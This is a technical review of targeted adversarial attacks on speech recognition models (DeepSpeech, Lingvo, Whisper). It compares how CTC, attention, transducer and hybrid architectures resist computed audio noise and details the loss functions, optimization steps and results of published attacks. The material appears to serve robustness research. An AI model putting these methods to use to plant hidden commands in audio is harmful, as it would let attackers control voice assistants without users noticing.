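# How Speech Recognition Architecture Affects Vulnerability to Targeted Adversarial Attacks

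## The four recognizer designs and what a targeted attack has to change

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Most current recognizers rely mainly on neural networks, which can produce a badly wrong output after a small, deliberately computed change to the input. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. For speech, the change is usually faint noise added to a recording. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong transcript and often produces little more than misspellings, while a targeted attack aims for a sentence the attacker chose beforehand. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) computed such noise for arbitrary sentences against DeepSpeech, a neural recognizer, and the altered recordings sounded almost the same as the originals.

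Most of these attacks assume a white-box setting, where the attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to each audio sample would raise or lower a score computed from the model's output. The attacker uses it to adjust the audio in small steps, making the model more likely to output the chosen sentence.

The attack literature covers four main designs for turning sound into text: CTC models, attention encoder-decoders, transducers, and hybrid systems that join a neural network to a hidden Markov model. The question is whether one design is harder to control than another when the attacker knows each equally well and may add equally loud noise. An attack works through the recognizer's computations, so the comparison starts with them.

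### From sound to frames

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, 16,000 per second in DeepSpeech. The recognizer's front end cuts this list into short frames and describes each one by its energy at different frequencies. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) used 40 values for every 10 milliseconds of audio. A network called the encoder then turns the frames into a sequence of vectors, h₁ to hₙ, which is often shorter than the sequence of frames (eight times shorter in *Listen, Attend and Spell*). Each vector can carry information from the surrounding audio or even from the whole recording. These vectors are commonly called frames too.

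Text has no such regular timing. A training recording comes with its transcript, but nobody has marked which frames belong to which letters, and sometimes no sensible match exists. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the silent k in "knife". The four designs differ mainly in how they handle this missing alignment.

### CTC models

Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, introduced the method that gives CTC models their name. For every frame, the network outputs a probability for each symbol of the alphabet and for one extra symbol, the blank. An alignment picks one symbol per frame. To reduce an alignment to text, the recognizer first merges runs of the same symbol and then deletes the blanks. Many alignments reduce to the same text, and the probability of a text y is the sum over all of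 them:

P(y|x) = Σ P(a₁|h₁) × P(a₂|h₂) × … × P(aₙ|hₙ)

Here x is the recording and a₁ to aₙ are the symbols of one alignment. The CTC loss is −log P(y|x).

With three frames and the blank written as an underscore, five alignments reduce to the text "ab": `aab`, `abb`, `_ab`, `a_b` and `ab_`. Only `a_a` reduces to "aa", because the two letters would merge without a blank between them. If the network gives a, b and blank a probability of one third each in every frame, each alignment has probability 1/27. The text "ab" therefore has probability 5/27 and "aa" has 1/27, for losses of 1.69 and 3.30 in natural logarithms. The number of alignments grows quickly with length. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives a count of almost 10⁴⁰ for 50 letters without repeats over 100 frames. Dynamic programming makes the sum practical to compute by merging alignments that have reached the same point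 of the text at the same frame.

An attacker who minimizes this loss does not have to decide when each letter of the target sentence should occur. The gradient gives the most weight to the alignments that are already most probable. The target cannot have more letters than the recording has frames, and each doubled letter requires an extra frame.

The formula has no term linking one frame's symbol to another's, so the outputs are independent of each other once the encoder has produced its vectors. Hannun gives the example of a speaker who says "triple A", which can be correctly transcribed as "triple A" or "AAA". After a first letter A, a second A should become very likely and r very unlikely, but a CTC model cannot represent this dependence.

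The two common ways to read text off the frame probabilities are greedy decoding, which takes the most probable symbol in every frame, then merges repeats and removes blanks, and beam search, which keeps a list of candidate texts and adds up the probabilities of each one's alignments. The two methods can produce different texts. If a recording has two frames, and in each the network gives the blank 0.6 and the letter a 0.4, greedy decoding picks the blank twice and outputs nothing, even though `aa`, `a_` and `_a` together give the text "a" a probability of 0.64. An attacker could therefore push the loss on a target quite low and still fail against a greedy decoder.

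### Attention encoder-decoders

The model of Chan and colleagues, known as LAS, has no blank and no sum over alignments. A second network, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time, where a token is a letter or a piece of a word. At each step the decoder holds a state that summarizes what it has written so far. It scores this state against every frame of the recording and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The weighted average of the frames, called the context vector, goes into the prediction of the next token together with the state. The process ends when the decoder emits a special end-of-sentence token. The probability of a text of m tokens is a plain product:

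P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|y₁, x) × … × P(yₘ|y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)

In practice, the weights mostly move from left to right, although the basic design doesn't force them to. Chan and colleagues found that after training, the weights typically concentrate on only a few frames at each step.

The loss is token-by-token cross-entropy, the sum of the negative logarithms of the factors. During training the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens, but in use it receives its own predictions, and an error in these can corrupt everything that follows. Chan and colleagues reduced this mismatch by feeding the model its own guesses 10% of the time during training, and the word error rate on Google voice search recordings fell from 16.2% to 14.1%.

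The attacker faces the same mismatch, since the attack loss is computed as if the earlier target tokens were already in place. The mismatch stops mattering once the whole target sentence has a probability above one half, because every factor in the product must then also exceed one half, and greedy decoding will output the target. A total loss below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) therefore guarantees success against an attention decoder that decodes greedily. The two-frame example above shows that this guarantee does not hold for greedy CTC decoding.

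### Transducers

Graves (2012), in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed the transducer because CTC cannot produce an output longer than its input and does not model how outputs depend on one another. A transducer has an encoder for the audio and a prediction network that receives only the tokens emitted so far. The model combines the two into one set of probabilities over tokens and a blank. Unlike in CTC, only the blank moves the model on to the next frame. After an ordinary token, the model stays at the same frame and may emit another.

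Each alignment is a path through a grid, with audio frames along one side and the target text along the other. A blank moves the path forward one frame, and a token moves it forward one position in the text. The transducer loss is the negative logarithm of the summed probability of all paths that spell out the text. This sum is computed recursively. The probability of reaching a grid point is the probability of reaching the point one frame earlier times the probability of a blank there, plus the probability of reaching the point one token earlier times the probability of the correct next token there.

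There are six such paths for "ab" over three frames, compared with five alignments in CTC. There are also six for "aa", since doubled letters need no separating blank. The transducer's outputs are still partly independent. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that the next output depends on which tokens came before, but not on the frames at which the model emitted them. *RNN-Transducer-based Losses for Speech Recognition on Noisy Targets* (2025) points out that the transducer's loss, like CTC's, covers every possible alignment.

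### Hybrid systems

The oldest of the four designs keeps sound and language apart. A hidden Markov model describes each speech sound as a short chain of states, usually with separate versions of the sound for different neighbouring sounds. This can give thousands of states. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe how neural networks took over the task of judging which state fits a given stretch of audio. The network outputs a probability for every state at every frame. Its usual training loss is frame-level cross-entropy:

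loss = −log P(s₁|x) − log P(s₂|x) − … − log P(sₙ|x)

where s₁ to sₙ are the correct states. These labels have to come from somewhere, and an earlier recognizer supplies them by forced alignment, a procedure that fits a known transcript to a recording.

The network in a hybrid system doesn't output text, so a separate search has to find the words. The network gives the probability of a state given the audio, but the search needs the likelihood of the audio given a state. As *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) explains, the system uses Bayes' rule to convert between them, dividing the network's probability for a state by that state's frequency in the training data. Kaldi, a widely used open-source toolkit, then searches a graph called HCLG, named after its four layers: the Markov states (H), the rules for neighbouring sounds (C), the pronunciation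 lexicon (L) and the grammar or language model (G). The standard search method, Viterbi beam search (also described in *ASRPU*, a 2022 paper on recognition hardware), follows the best-scoring paths through the graph and drops the weak ones as it goes.

Some authors also use "hybrid" for a different design, the joint CTC/attention model. This model places a CTC output and an attention decoder on the same encoder and may combine their scores.

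### The attack as an optimization problem

All four designs have a loss that is small when the model gives the desired output a high probability. In training, the loss stays attached to the correct transcript and the weights change. In an attack the weights stay fixed, the attacker's sentence replaces the correct transcript, and the audio changes. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the general problem in a form that amounts to this:

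minimize ℓ(x + δ, y) + α‖δ‖ subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

The recording is x, the noise is δ, the sentence the attacker wants transcribed is y, and ℓ is the loss of the model under attack. The size of the noise, ‖δ‖, is usually the amplitude of its loudest sample, and ε is the maximum size allowed. The weight α controls how strongly the optimization favors noise quieter than that limit; many attacks set α to zero.

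Projected gradient descent, or PGD, solves the version with a fixed ceiling. It repeats one step:

δ ← clip(δ − η · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each audio sample, so each sample moves up or down by the same amount η. If a sample goes past the ceiling, the clip function sets it back to the ceiling.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the quietest noise that works. In the form that Carlini and Wagner first used for audio, it solves

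minimize ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, y) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

where ‖δ‖² is now the summed energy of the noise, c sets the importance of the target sentence, and dBₓ(δ) is the peak level of the noise relative to the recording. Once the attack finds a noise that produces the sentence, it lowers τ and starts again from there, until it can no longer succeed.

The two methods thus measure robustness differently. PGD fixes the noise limit, so its attacks fail more often against a robust model. The Carlini-Wagner attack usually keeps trying to produce the target transcript for as long as it can, so a robust model is one that requires louder noise. A comparison of architectures can use either method but must use the same one for every model.

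### What the gradient reaches

This kind of attack can only control the parts of a recognizer that it can differentiate through. In principle, the front end is not an obstacle. Carlini and Wagner computed gradients through the whole feature calculation, back to the raw samples. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues did the same for Kaldi in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) by rebuilding its preprocessing as extra network layers. The recognizer designs differ in what comes after the encoder.

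| Design | Loss on the attacker's sentence | The gradient passes through | Outside the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC model | CTC loss | Front end, encoder, symbol probabilities of each frame | Greedy or beam search, external language model |
| Attention encoder-decoder | Token-by-token cross-entropy | Front end, encoder, attention weights, decoder states | Beam search, rules on output length, external language model |
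| Transducer | Transducer loss | Front end, encoder, the layer that combines audio and text | Beam search, external language model |
| Hybrid system | Frame-level cross-entropy on chosen states | Front end, acoustic network | Choice of states, pronunciation lexicon, word graph, language model |

Transducers differ from attention models in a way the table doesn't show. A transducer's prediction network receives only text, so its output is constant for a fixed target sentence, and the noise can act only through the encoder. In an attention model, the context vectors feed back into the decoder's state, so noise can also change how the decoder treats the tokens it has already written.

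Only the hybrid design requires the attacker to translate the target sentence into a specific state for each frame before optimization can begin. Many state sequences would work equally well, because people can say the same words at different speeds. Schönherr and colleagues used forced alignment to pick a sequence that suits the recording.

The decoder's search discards candidates, which leaves attackers no gradient to follow. They usually minimize the loss instead and run the real decoder from time to time to check the transcription. This can fail when the loss does not match the decoder. Carlini and Wagner refined their attack with a loss suited to greedy decoding, which made the noise quieter, but under beam search the output was often close to the target without matching it exactly.

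An external language model is a subtler case. It is a separate model, trained on text, that scores how plausible a sentence is. In the most common arrangement, shallow fusion, the recognizer adds the logarithm of this score, times a weight γ, to its own. Write Q for the language model's probability. The target y then beats a rival transcript r only if

log P(y|x + δ) − log P(r|x + δ) > γ · (log Q(r) − log Q(y))

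The right-hand side contains no audio, so the noise cannot change it, and adding the language model's score for the target to the attack loss would leave the gradient unchanged. The language model does change the margin by which the acoustic score must favor the target. That margin is large when the attacker wants an odd sentence in place of an ordinary one, and it can be negative when the attacker's sentence is the more ordinary one. The fixed weights in a hybrid system's word graph have much the same effect, but a sentence with no path through the graph also cannot be produced at any noise level.

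### How researchers score an attack

Target WER is the word error rate measured against the attacker's sentence. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in that sentence. If the target is "open the door" and the recognizer outputs "open a door now", one substitution and one insertion give a target WER of 67%. A low value means the attack worked. Target WER can exceed 100% because a recognizer that still transcribes the original speech may insert more words than the target contains.

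The success rate is the share of recordings for which the output matches the attacker's sentence exactly. The "open a door now" case counts as a failure, so a model can have a success rate of zero even with a fairly low target WER.

Loudness also has two common measures. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, compares energies over the whole recording: SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σx² / Σδ²). Higher values mean quieter noise. The relative peak level compares only the loudest samples: 20 · log₁₀(max|δ| / max|x|). It is normally negative, and at −20 dB the loudest sample of the noise is a tenth as large as the loudest sample of the speech. Neither measures what people hear. Loud sounds mask quieter ones at nearby frequencies, so a listener may miss noise that carries considerable energy. Schönherr and colleagues rejected SNR for their own work for this reason.

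### Why the architecture might matter

*Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) tests CTC, attention and transducer models against universal perturbations, which are single sounds meant to work on any recording. The paper offers architectural reasons for the differences between the models. These explanations were made after the results were known and cover only one type of attack, but they are specific enough to test.

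They attribute CTC's robustness to its independent outputs. If a stretch of audio stays clean, its frames still produce the same letters, because there is no decoder state to spread errors from elsewhere. To replace a long sentence, the attacker would have to change the output of every frame that carries a letter. The weakness in this argument is that independence begins only after the encoder. Many encoders mix information from the entire recording into every vector, so noise in one place can disturb frames far away. Independence might even help an attacker whose noise covers the whole recording, because the output layer does not penalize implausible strings of letters.

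An attack on an attention model may succeed without overriding all of the speech. Lu and colleagues observed an attention model whose weights settled on the start of the recording, where the perturbation was. The decoder output the target and then the end-of-sentence token, without using the rest of the speech. CTC models and transducers cannot stop early because they have to process every frame. Prabhavalkar and colleagues cite work on ordinary recognition that fits this idea, in which attention models did very poorly on long or noisy recordings because their alignments are so flexible. Stopping early should help an attacker most when the noise covers only part of the speech, and less when the attacker computes new noise for the full length of one recording.

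A decoder's dependence on earlier tokens could make a targeted attack harder or easier. Such a decoder learns something about which word sequences are likely. Chan and colleagues found that restricting LAS to dictionary words did not change its error rate, since it already spelled real words almost all the time. An attacker should therefore need stronger acoustic evidence to make this kind of decoder output a strange sentence. But once the first words are in place, the decoder's learned word patterns make their natural continuation more likely, and a corrupted state can persist into clean audio. Lu and colleagues suspected that this persistence explains why attacks on transducers succeeded more often when the sound was played before the speech than when it was laid over it.

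The transducer is the most informative case for separating these ideas because it depends on earlier tokens, as attention models do, but moves through the audio frame by frame, as CTC models do. If transducers proved about as hard to attack as CTC models, and attention models proved much easier, free-moving attention would be the more likely cause of the difference. If transducers proved as easy to attack as attention models, the dependence on earlier tokens would be the more likely cause.

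Alternatively, the output design may hardly matter. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that a simple lookup table over the last few tokens can replace a transducer's large prediction network, and conclude that most of the power of these models lies in the encoder. Much of the vulnerability may lie there too. If so, attacks on models with the same encoder should need about the same amount of noise, whatever the output design, and a difference in vulnerability between two published systems could come from their encoders, front ends or training data. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that holds those three fixed and changes the output layer and its loss.

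## DeepSpeech: attacking a CTC model

The first targeted attacks on neural speech recognizers were against CTC models. In 2017, an attacker could apparently steer such a model only towards sentences that sounded like the original speech. A year later, Carlini and Wagner could make one output any sentence they chose. The earlier limit was mostly due to the weakness of the attack rather than a property of speech recognition.

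### The Houdini attack

In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked a network modelled on DeepSpeech 2, a CTC recognizer from Baidu. The network took spectrograms as input and, without a language model, had a word error rate of 12% on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. They wanted to attack the word error rate directly, but it has no useful gradient because most small changes to the audio don't change any words in the output. Their substitute loss, also called Houdini, is the error between the model's output and a reference text, multiplied by the probability that a standard normal random number exceeds the reference text's score minus the output's score. An untargeted attack raises this loss with the correct transcript as the reference, and a targeted attack lowers it with the attacker's sentence as the reference.

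The untargeted version worked well, with a word error rate (WER) at the lowest noise level 2.3 times as high as the same attack using the ordinary CTC loss. For the targeted version, Cisse and colleagues changed the audio step by step to move the transcription towards a chosen sentence. When that sentence sounded unlike the original speech, the transcription became wrong but did not come close to the target. Even when the two sounded similar, the transcription matched the target only roughly. With a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target "a green thank saint frenzier", they got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", a WER of 60% against the target. Their other printed example has a WER of 125% against its target. They concluded that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" for speech than for the image models they had also attacked.

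The loss may explain part of the failure. Cisse and colleagues define the score of a text as the sum over all its alignments, which in a CTC model is the text's probability. A target far from the current text can start with a probability so close to zero that its gradient nearly vanishes, while the gradient for the current text stays large. The optimization would then push the model away from its current text while barely moving it towards the target, which fits what they observed. The CTC loss avoids this by taking the logarithm. The gradient of −log P is the gradient of P divided by P, so it doesn't vanish as P shrinks.

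### How Carlini and Wagner computed the noise

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open-source version of the original DeepSpeech, also a CTC model. Its front end turns the audio into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. In the code they later released, the calculation applies a high-pass filter and cuts the waveform into overlapping windows of 512 samples, one every 320 samples. It then uses a Fourier transform to find the energy at each frequency, groups these energies into bands with a set of filters, takes logarithms, and applies a cosine transform. The result is 26 numbers per frame, at 50 frames per second. All of these operations have gradients, which Carlini and Wagner obtained by rewriting the calculation in the same software framework as the network.

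According to Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, the earlier Houdini attack altered spectrograms instead of recordings because it could not carry the gradient through the feature calculation. The altered spectrogram must then be converted back into sound. In the reviews of *Houdini* (2017) for the machine-learning conference NIPS, one reviewer reported a buzzing in the sample files and suspected that this conversion caused it.

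The attack then runs the Carlini-Wagner optimization with the CTC loss. The Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each variable, changes all the audio samples together. The public code checks the transcript every ten steps and, after each success, multiplies the noise limit by 0.8, lowering it by about 2 dB. If the noise is already quieter than the limit, the code first lowers the limit to the noise's level. The final noise is the quietest the search found, so quieter noise might also work.

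Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 optimization steps. One recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when they processed ten together. In slides for a talk on the work, they describe the CTC loss as the only necessary change from attacks on image classifiers. They also list practical details, such as adding random noise during the optimization so that the result would survive rounding to 16-bit numbers.

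The many small steps were essential. On images, a single large step along the sign of the gradient is often enough. On DeepSpeech, moving in that direction reduced the loss quickly at first, but the loss levelled off far from the target. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the strongly nonlinear feature calculation and the long chain of recurrent steps. A single step could still cause misspellings, so testing with this method alone would have shown that DeepSpeech was vulnerable to untargeted attacks but made it look safe from targeted ones.

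In the plotted example, the transcript matched the target sentence only when the CTC loss fell below 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for that sentence. The model can output the target at such a low probability because the remaining probability is spread over an enormous number of other texts.

### Results on 100 recordings

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences read by volunteers. For each clip, they chose ten wrong transcripts at random, excluding any that the clip was too short to produce. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 pairs of clip and transcript. The peak level of the added noise averaged 31 dB below that of the speech, so the loudest sample of the noise was about 3% as large as the loudest sample of the speech. In one example on their demonstration page, the attack changes the transcript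 from "without the dataset the article is useless" to "okay google browse to evil dot com".

Carlini and Wagner called their mean distortion of −31 dB nearly inaudible, comparing it to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. But a year later, Qin and colleagues, including Carlini, wrote that people could easily identify the noise in existing targeted attacks on speech. The distortion also varied widely, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB, or from about 18% to about 0.5% of the speech's peak amplitude.

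Some of this spread comes from sentence length. Each extra character in the target required noise about 0.1 dB louder. Longer original sentences were easier to change, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, although Carlini and Wagner could not establish this with statistical significance. Another of their experiments partly explains why longer originals were easier to change. Making DeepSpeech write nothing took noise below −45 dB, much quieter than for a typical sentence. With a long recording, an attacker can silence the unwanted sounds and keep a sequence that already resembles the target. A short recording offers less to keep, so the noise has to create new letters.

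Creating text was indeed harder. Starting from five-second clips of classical music, the attack needed 20,000 steps and noise at −20 dB on average. The longest targets had 50 characters per second, one for every frame, which is the most that DeepSpeech can output. The attack still worked, with noise at −18 dB on average. Such a target has only one possible alignment, so the attacker cannot choose when each letter occurs.

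### A second stage fitted to greedy decoding

Minimizing the CTC loss adds more noise than the attack needs, because the loss keeps falling as letters that are already correct become more certain. If the target is "open the door" and the model already outputs "open the doom", only the last letter has to change, but the optimization also adds noise to make all the other letters more certain.

Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage. They take the successful noise from the first stage and record the most probable symbol in every frame, including blanks, which fixes one alignment of the target sentence. For each frame, a new loss then measures how far the fixed symbol's score is below the highest score among the other symbols. Once the fixed symbol scores highest, the loss for that frame is zero and the optimization can make the noise quieter. Each frame also has its own weight, because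 some characters are harder to produce than others and a single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest one.

The second stage lowered the mean noise level from −31 to −38 dB, which cuts the noise's peak amplitude by more than half. However, the new loss only makes the target symbol the most probable one in each frame. This is enough for greedy decoding, but under beam search the noise often missed the exact target.

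Suppose the attacker wants the model to output nothing in the earlier two-frame example, where the blank probability is 0.6 in each frame. The second-stage loss is already zero, but beam search still outputs "a". The attacker only has to raise the blank probability to 0.71 in each frame to fool beam search too. The empty text then has a probability just above one half, so both decoders output it.

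Real recordings have many more frames and symbols, but the same reasoning applies. The second-stage noise fails under beam search because the optimization stopped as soon as greedy decoding produced the target phrase. An attacker who expects beam search can require a larger lead in each frame or keep the CTC loss, which already counts all alignments of the target. Carlini and Wagner say that the restriction to greedy decoding first appears in the second stage. The 7 dB difference between the two stages doesn't measure how much beam search protects the model, because the second stage also gained from the separate weights and extra optimization, and the experiment had no equally efficient loss for beam search.

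The choice of decoder matters because DeepSpeech does not normally use greedy decoding. Taori and colleagues report that it typically uses beam search with 500 candidates, and that they switched to greedy decoding to follow the earlier attack. The documentation page *CTC beam search decoder*, from a later version of DeepSpeech, describes beam search as the method even without an external language model. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything, including the decoding algorithm and its settings. By that definition, a white-box test of beam search has to use noise computed for beam search.

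### Noise that works only under exact conditions

A little random noise, too weak to disturb the recognition of normal speech, was also enough to keep DeepSpeech from transcribing the attacker's sentence. Carlini and Wagner then optimized the attack over random noise and obtained recordings that still worked with noise added at −30 dB, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder. They also optimized the attack to survive MP3 compression. Compression has no convenient gradient, so they computed the gradient as if compression left the audio unchanged. Individual steps were probably wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps. The resulting perturbation survived compression but was about 15 dB louder.

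Unlike the beam search test, these two experiments measured what it takes to adapt the attack. If MP3 compression had been tested only on the original noise, it might have looked like a complete defense.

The 2018 recordings also failed when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack on a newer recognizer. The attack's optimization includes simulated room acoustics and timing shifts. Each sound was played ten times through a small portable speaker and recorded with a laptop microphone, and only perfect transcripts counted as successes. Giving more weight to hiding the noise from listeners unexpectedly made the attack more effective, but required many more steps.

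Switching to another model usually defeats targeted noise as well. *SoK* reports that noise optimized for one neural recognizer is unlikely to work on another, even if both have the same architecture, training data, settings and random seed. Small random differences in graphics processor computations are enough to make the trained models differ. Cisse and colleagues degraded Google Voice's transcripts with recordings made for their own model, but they counted any wrong transcript as a success. If targeted noise can fail on a near copy of the model it was made for, its failure on a model with a different decoder is not evidence that the decoder is robust.

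### The limits of a test on one model

The attack on DeepSpeech shows that a white-box attacker can fully control a CTC model despite its independent outputs. Carlini and Wagner attacked only one trained model, so their result can't show whether independent outputs make control easier or harder. The success rate would not help rank architectures, because an attack that may use louder noise could also reach 100% on a much more robust model. The noise level could distinguish two models, but the mean of −31 dB is of little use without a figure for another model on the same recordings and targets. The 95% interval for this one model is 30 dB wide, so a different choice of sentences could easily shift the mean by several decibels.

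Even on the same model, results depend heavily on the attack. Taori and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech on the same 100 clips, also with greedy decoding, but without using its weights. They improved the noise by trial and error and by estimating gradients from the model's output scores. The attack produced the exact target in only 35% of cases, even though each target was just two common words. The comparison with Houdini is less direct because Houdini was tested on a different CTC network with a different input, and no one ran both attacks on the same model. Later experiments ran the same attacks on both DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer.

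Apart from its losses, little in the 2018 method is specific to CTC. The gradient through the features, the optimizer and the shrinking noise limit would work just as well with the token-by-token cross-entropy loss of an attention encoder-decoder.

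## Lingvo and Whisper: attacking attention encoder-decoders

In 2019, Qin and colleagues adapted the DeepSpeech attack to Lingvo, a LAS-style attention encoder-decoder from Google, by replacing the CTC loss with token-by-token cross-entropy. They made Lingvo output the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings they tried. Attacking Whisper, a much larger attention model that OpenAI released in 2022, required one more change, involving the first token of the target.

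### Training-style loss and free-running decoding

In teacher forcing, a decoder receives the correct earlier tokens, as it usually does in training. *Attention Forcing for Sequence-to-sequence Model Training* (2019) uses the term free running for a decoder that continues from its own output. Most attacks compute their loss with teacher forcing but have to succeed in free running. For the target "open the door", the attacker feeds the decoder "open the" and measures the probability of "door". The loss on "door" can be close to zero even if the decoder would never write "open" in free running.

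The total loss is therefore a poor guide to success. Suppose a target has 20 tokens, and each has a probability of 0.6 when the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens. The total loss is 10.2, and the whole sentence has a probability of only about 0.00004. Greedy decoding still outputs the target exactly, because each target token is the most probable one at its step. Suppose instead that the first token has a probability of 0.4, a rival token has 0.6, and the remaining 19 target tokens are certain given the first. The loss is only 0.92, but greedy decoding picks the rival and then continues from a prefix that the attack was not optimized for.

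Beam search could make the second attack succeed, since it keeps the target's first token as a runner-up. The full target has a probability of 0.4, while a text that starts with the rival token has a probability of 0.6 times those of all its later tokens. The target therefore wins unless the rival's later tokens have a combined probability of more than two thirds. In the first case, beam search could make an attack fail that works under greedy decoding, because a rival text with an unlikely first token and a nearly certain continuation would easily have a higher probability than the target's 0.00004.

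An attacker can also compute the loss in free-running mode, where the decoder continues from its own most probable token at each step. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this against two speech translation models, Seamless and Canary, although it describes the method as teacher forcing. Its loss compares each prediction with the target token at the same position. This loss follows the text that the decoder actually produces, but it handles early errors badly. If the decoder starts with "please" instead of "open", the loss still rewards "the" as the second token, even though "open" would now be the better continuation. The gradient also can't pass through the choice of a token, so it doesn't show how a different first token would change the rest. Once the decoder produces the beginning of the target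 correctly, the free-running and teacher-forced losses are the same up to that point.

### Lingvo: full sentences with hidden noise

Lingvo's encoder combines convolutional and recurrent layers, and its recurrent decoder outputs the text. Qin and colleagues attack it in two stages. In the first, they adjust the noise in 1,000 steps along the sign of the gradient, with a limit on how loud any sample of the noise can be. The limit starts at 2,000, about 6% of the largest value a 16-bit recording can hold, and shrinks after each success, as in the attack on DeepSpeech.

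The second stage uses auditory masking to make the noise harder to hear. For each short window of the recording, Qin and colleagues compute how loud a sound at each frequency could be before a listener would notice it. A second loss penalizes only the noise above this threshold, and the limit on the loudest sample no longer applies. Over 4,000 steps, the weight of the masking loss rises when the attack is working and falls when it is failing. Starting with the masking loss did not work well, because it is hard to push very loud noise below the threshold while also fooling the network.

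The recordings and target sentences came from LibriSpeech. Each target was about as long as the sentence it replaced, since Qin and colleagues considered it unrealistic to turn a clip of ten words into one of twenty. The two targets they print have 16 words each. All 1,000 attacks produced the exact target. On the unaltered recordings, Lingvo transcribed 58.6% of sentences perfectly, with a word error rate of 4.47%, so it output the attacker's sentences more reliably than the real ones. This difference is due more to the attack's effort than to the model, since the attack had 5,000 steps to fit each recording, while the speakers read their sentences only once.

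Masking made the noise harder to hear, but the attack did not need it to succeed. Qin and colleagues also ran the plain Carlini-Wagner method on 100 of the recordings with the same targets, and it succeeded every time. When listeners judged single recordings, 23% reported background noise in those with masked noise, 66% in those made with the plain method, and 19% in clean audio. The difference between masked and clean audio was not statistically significant. The masked noise was not completely inaudible, though. Listeners who could compare an altered recording with its original picked out the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

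Qin and colleagues report neither an SNR nor a relative peak level for these attacks, so we can't compare their distortion with the −31 dB for DeepSpeech. Either number would also be hard to interpret after the second stage, which can add energy wherever the speech masks it.

Their test with simulated room echoes suggests how attacks on this kind of decoder may fail. Neither the masked noise nor the plain Carlini-Wagner noise worked with the echoes, but noise optimized over many simulated rooms produced the exact target 63% of the time, with a word error rate (WER) of 14.5% measured against the target. Clean speech in the same rooms had a similar WER, 15.4%, but only 31% of sentences were completely right, so the attack's errors were concentrated in fewer sentences. If all sentences were equally long, a failed attack would have got about 39% of its words wrong, and a misrecognized clean sentence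 about 22%. This could be because one early error made the decoder get the rest of the sentence wrong, or because a few rooms were too difficult for the attack.

### Whisper and the first token

Whisper is a Transformer, a network that uses attention throughout instead of recurrent layers. OpenAI released it in five sizes, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. The English-only versions were trained on 438,000 hours of transcribed speech, and the multilingual ones on the same data plus another 243,000 hours. LibriSpeech, by comparison, contains about 1,000 hours.

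All this data made Whisper robust to ordinary noise, and Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it was also robust to adversarial noise. For the largest model, white noise as strong as the speech raised the word error rate from 1.6% to 32.6%. An untargeted attack raised it to 34.1% with noise at an SNR of 40 dB, which has a ten-thousandth of the white noise's energy.

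Targeted attacks were harder. The standard Carlini-Wagner method had trouble with Whisper, and Olivier and Raj found that the first token was especially difficult to push towards the target. They therefore counted it twice in the loss:

loss = (2ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + … + ℓₘ) / (m + 1)

Here ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy of token i, and m is the number of tokens. The difference between teacher forcing and free running probably explains why this helps. When the loss is computed for a later token, the decoder already has the beginning of the attacker's sentence, which makes the continuation more plausible. The first token has no preceding target text, so the noise alone has to outweigh the original speech. With equal weights, the average loss on a long target can fall considerably through the later tokens while the first one is still wrong. *GhostPrefix* (2026), which attacks several recognizers with a sound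 placed before the speech, also gives the first token extra weight when attacking Whisper.

Olivier and Raj tested the modified attack on 17 LibriSpeech recordings, always with the target "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They allowed 2,000 steps per recording, about 25 minutes for the medium model, and used Whisper's default beam search with five candidates.

| Whisper size | Parameters | English-only: success rate | English-only: mean SNR | Multilingual: success rate | Multilingual: mean SNR |
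|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 94% | 41.3 dB | 82% | 36.6 dB |
| Base | 74 million | 100% | 38.7 dB | 76% | 35.1 dB |
| Small | 244 million | 82% | 40.0 dB | 53% | 32.0 dB |
| Medium | 769 million | 76% | 40.5 dB | 65% | 29.5 dB |
| Large | 1,550 million | no such model | no such model | 82% | 26.6 dB |

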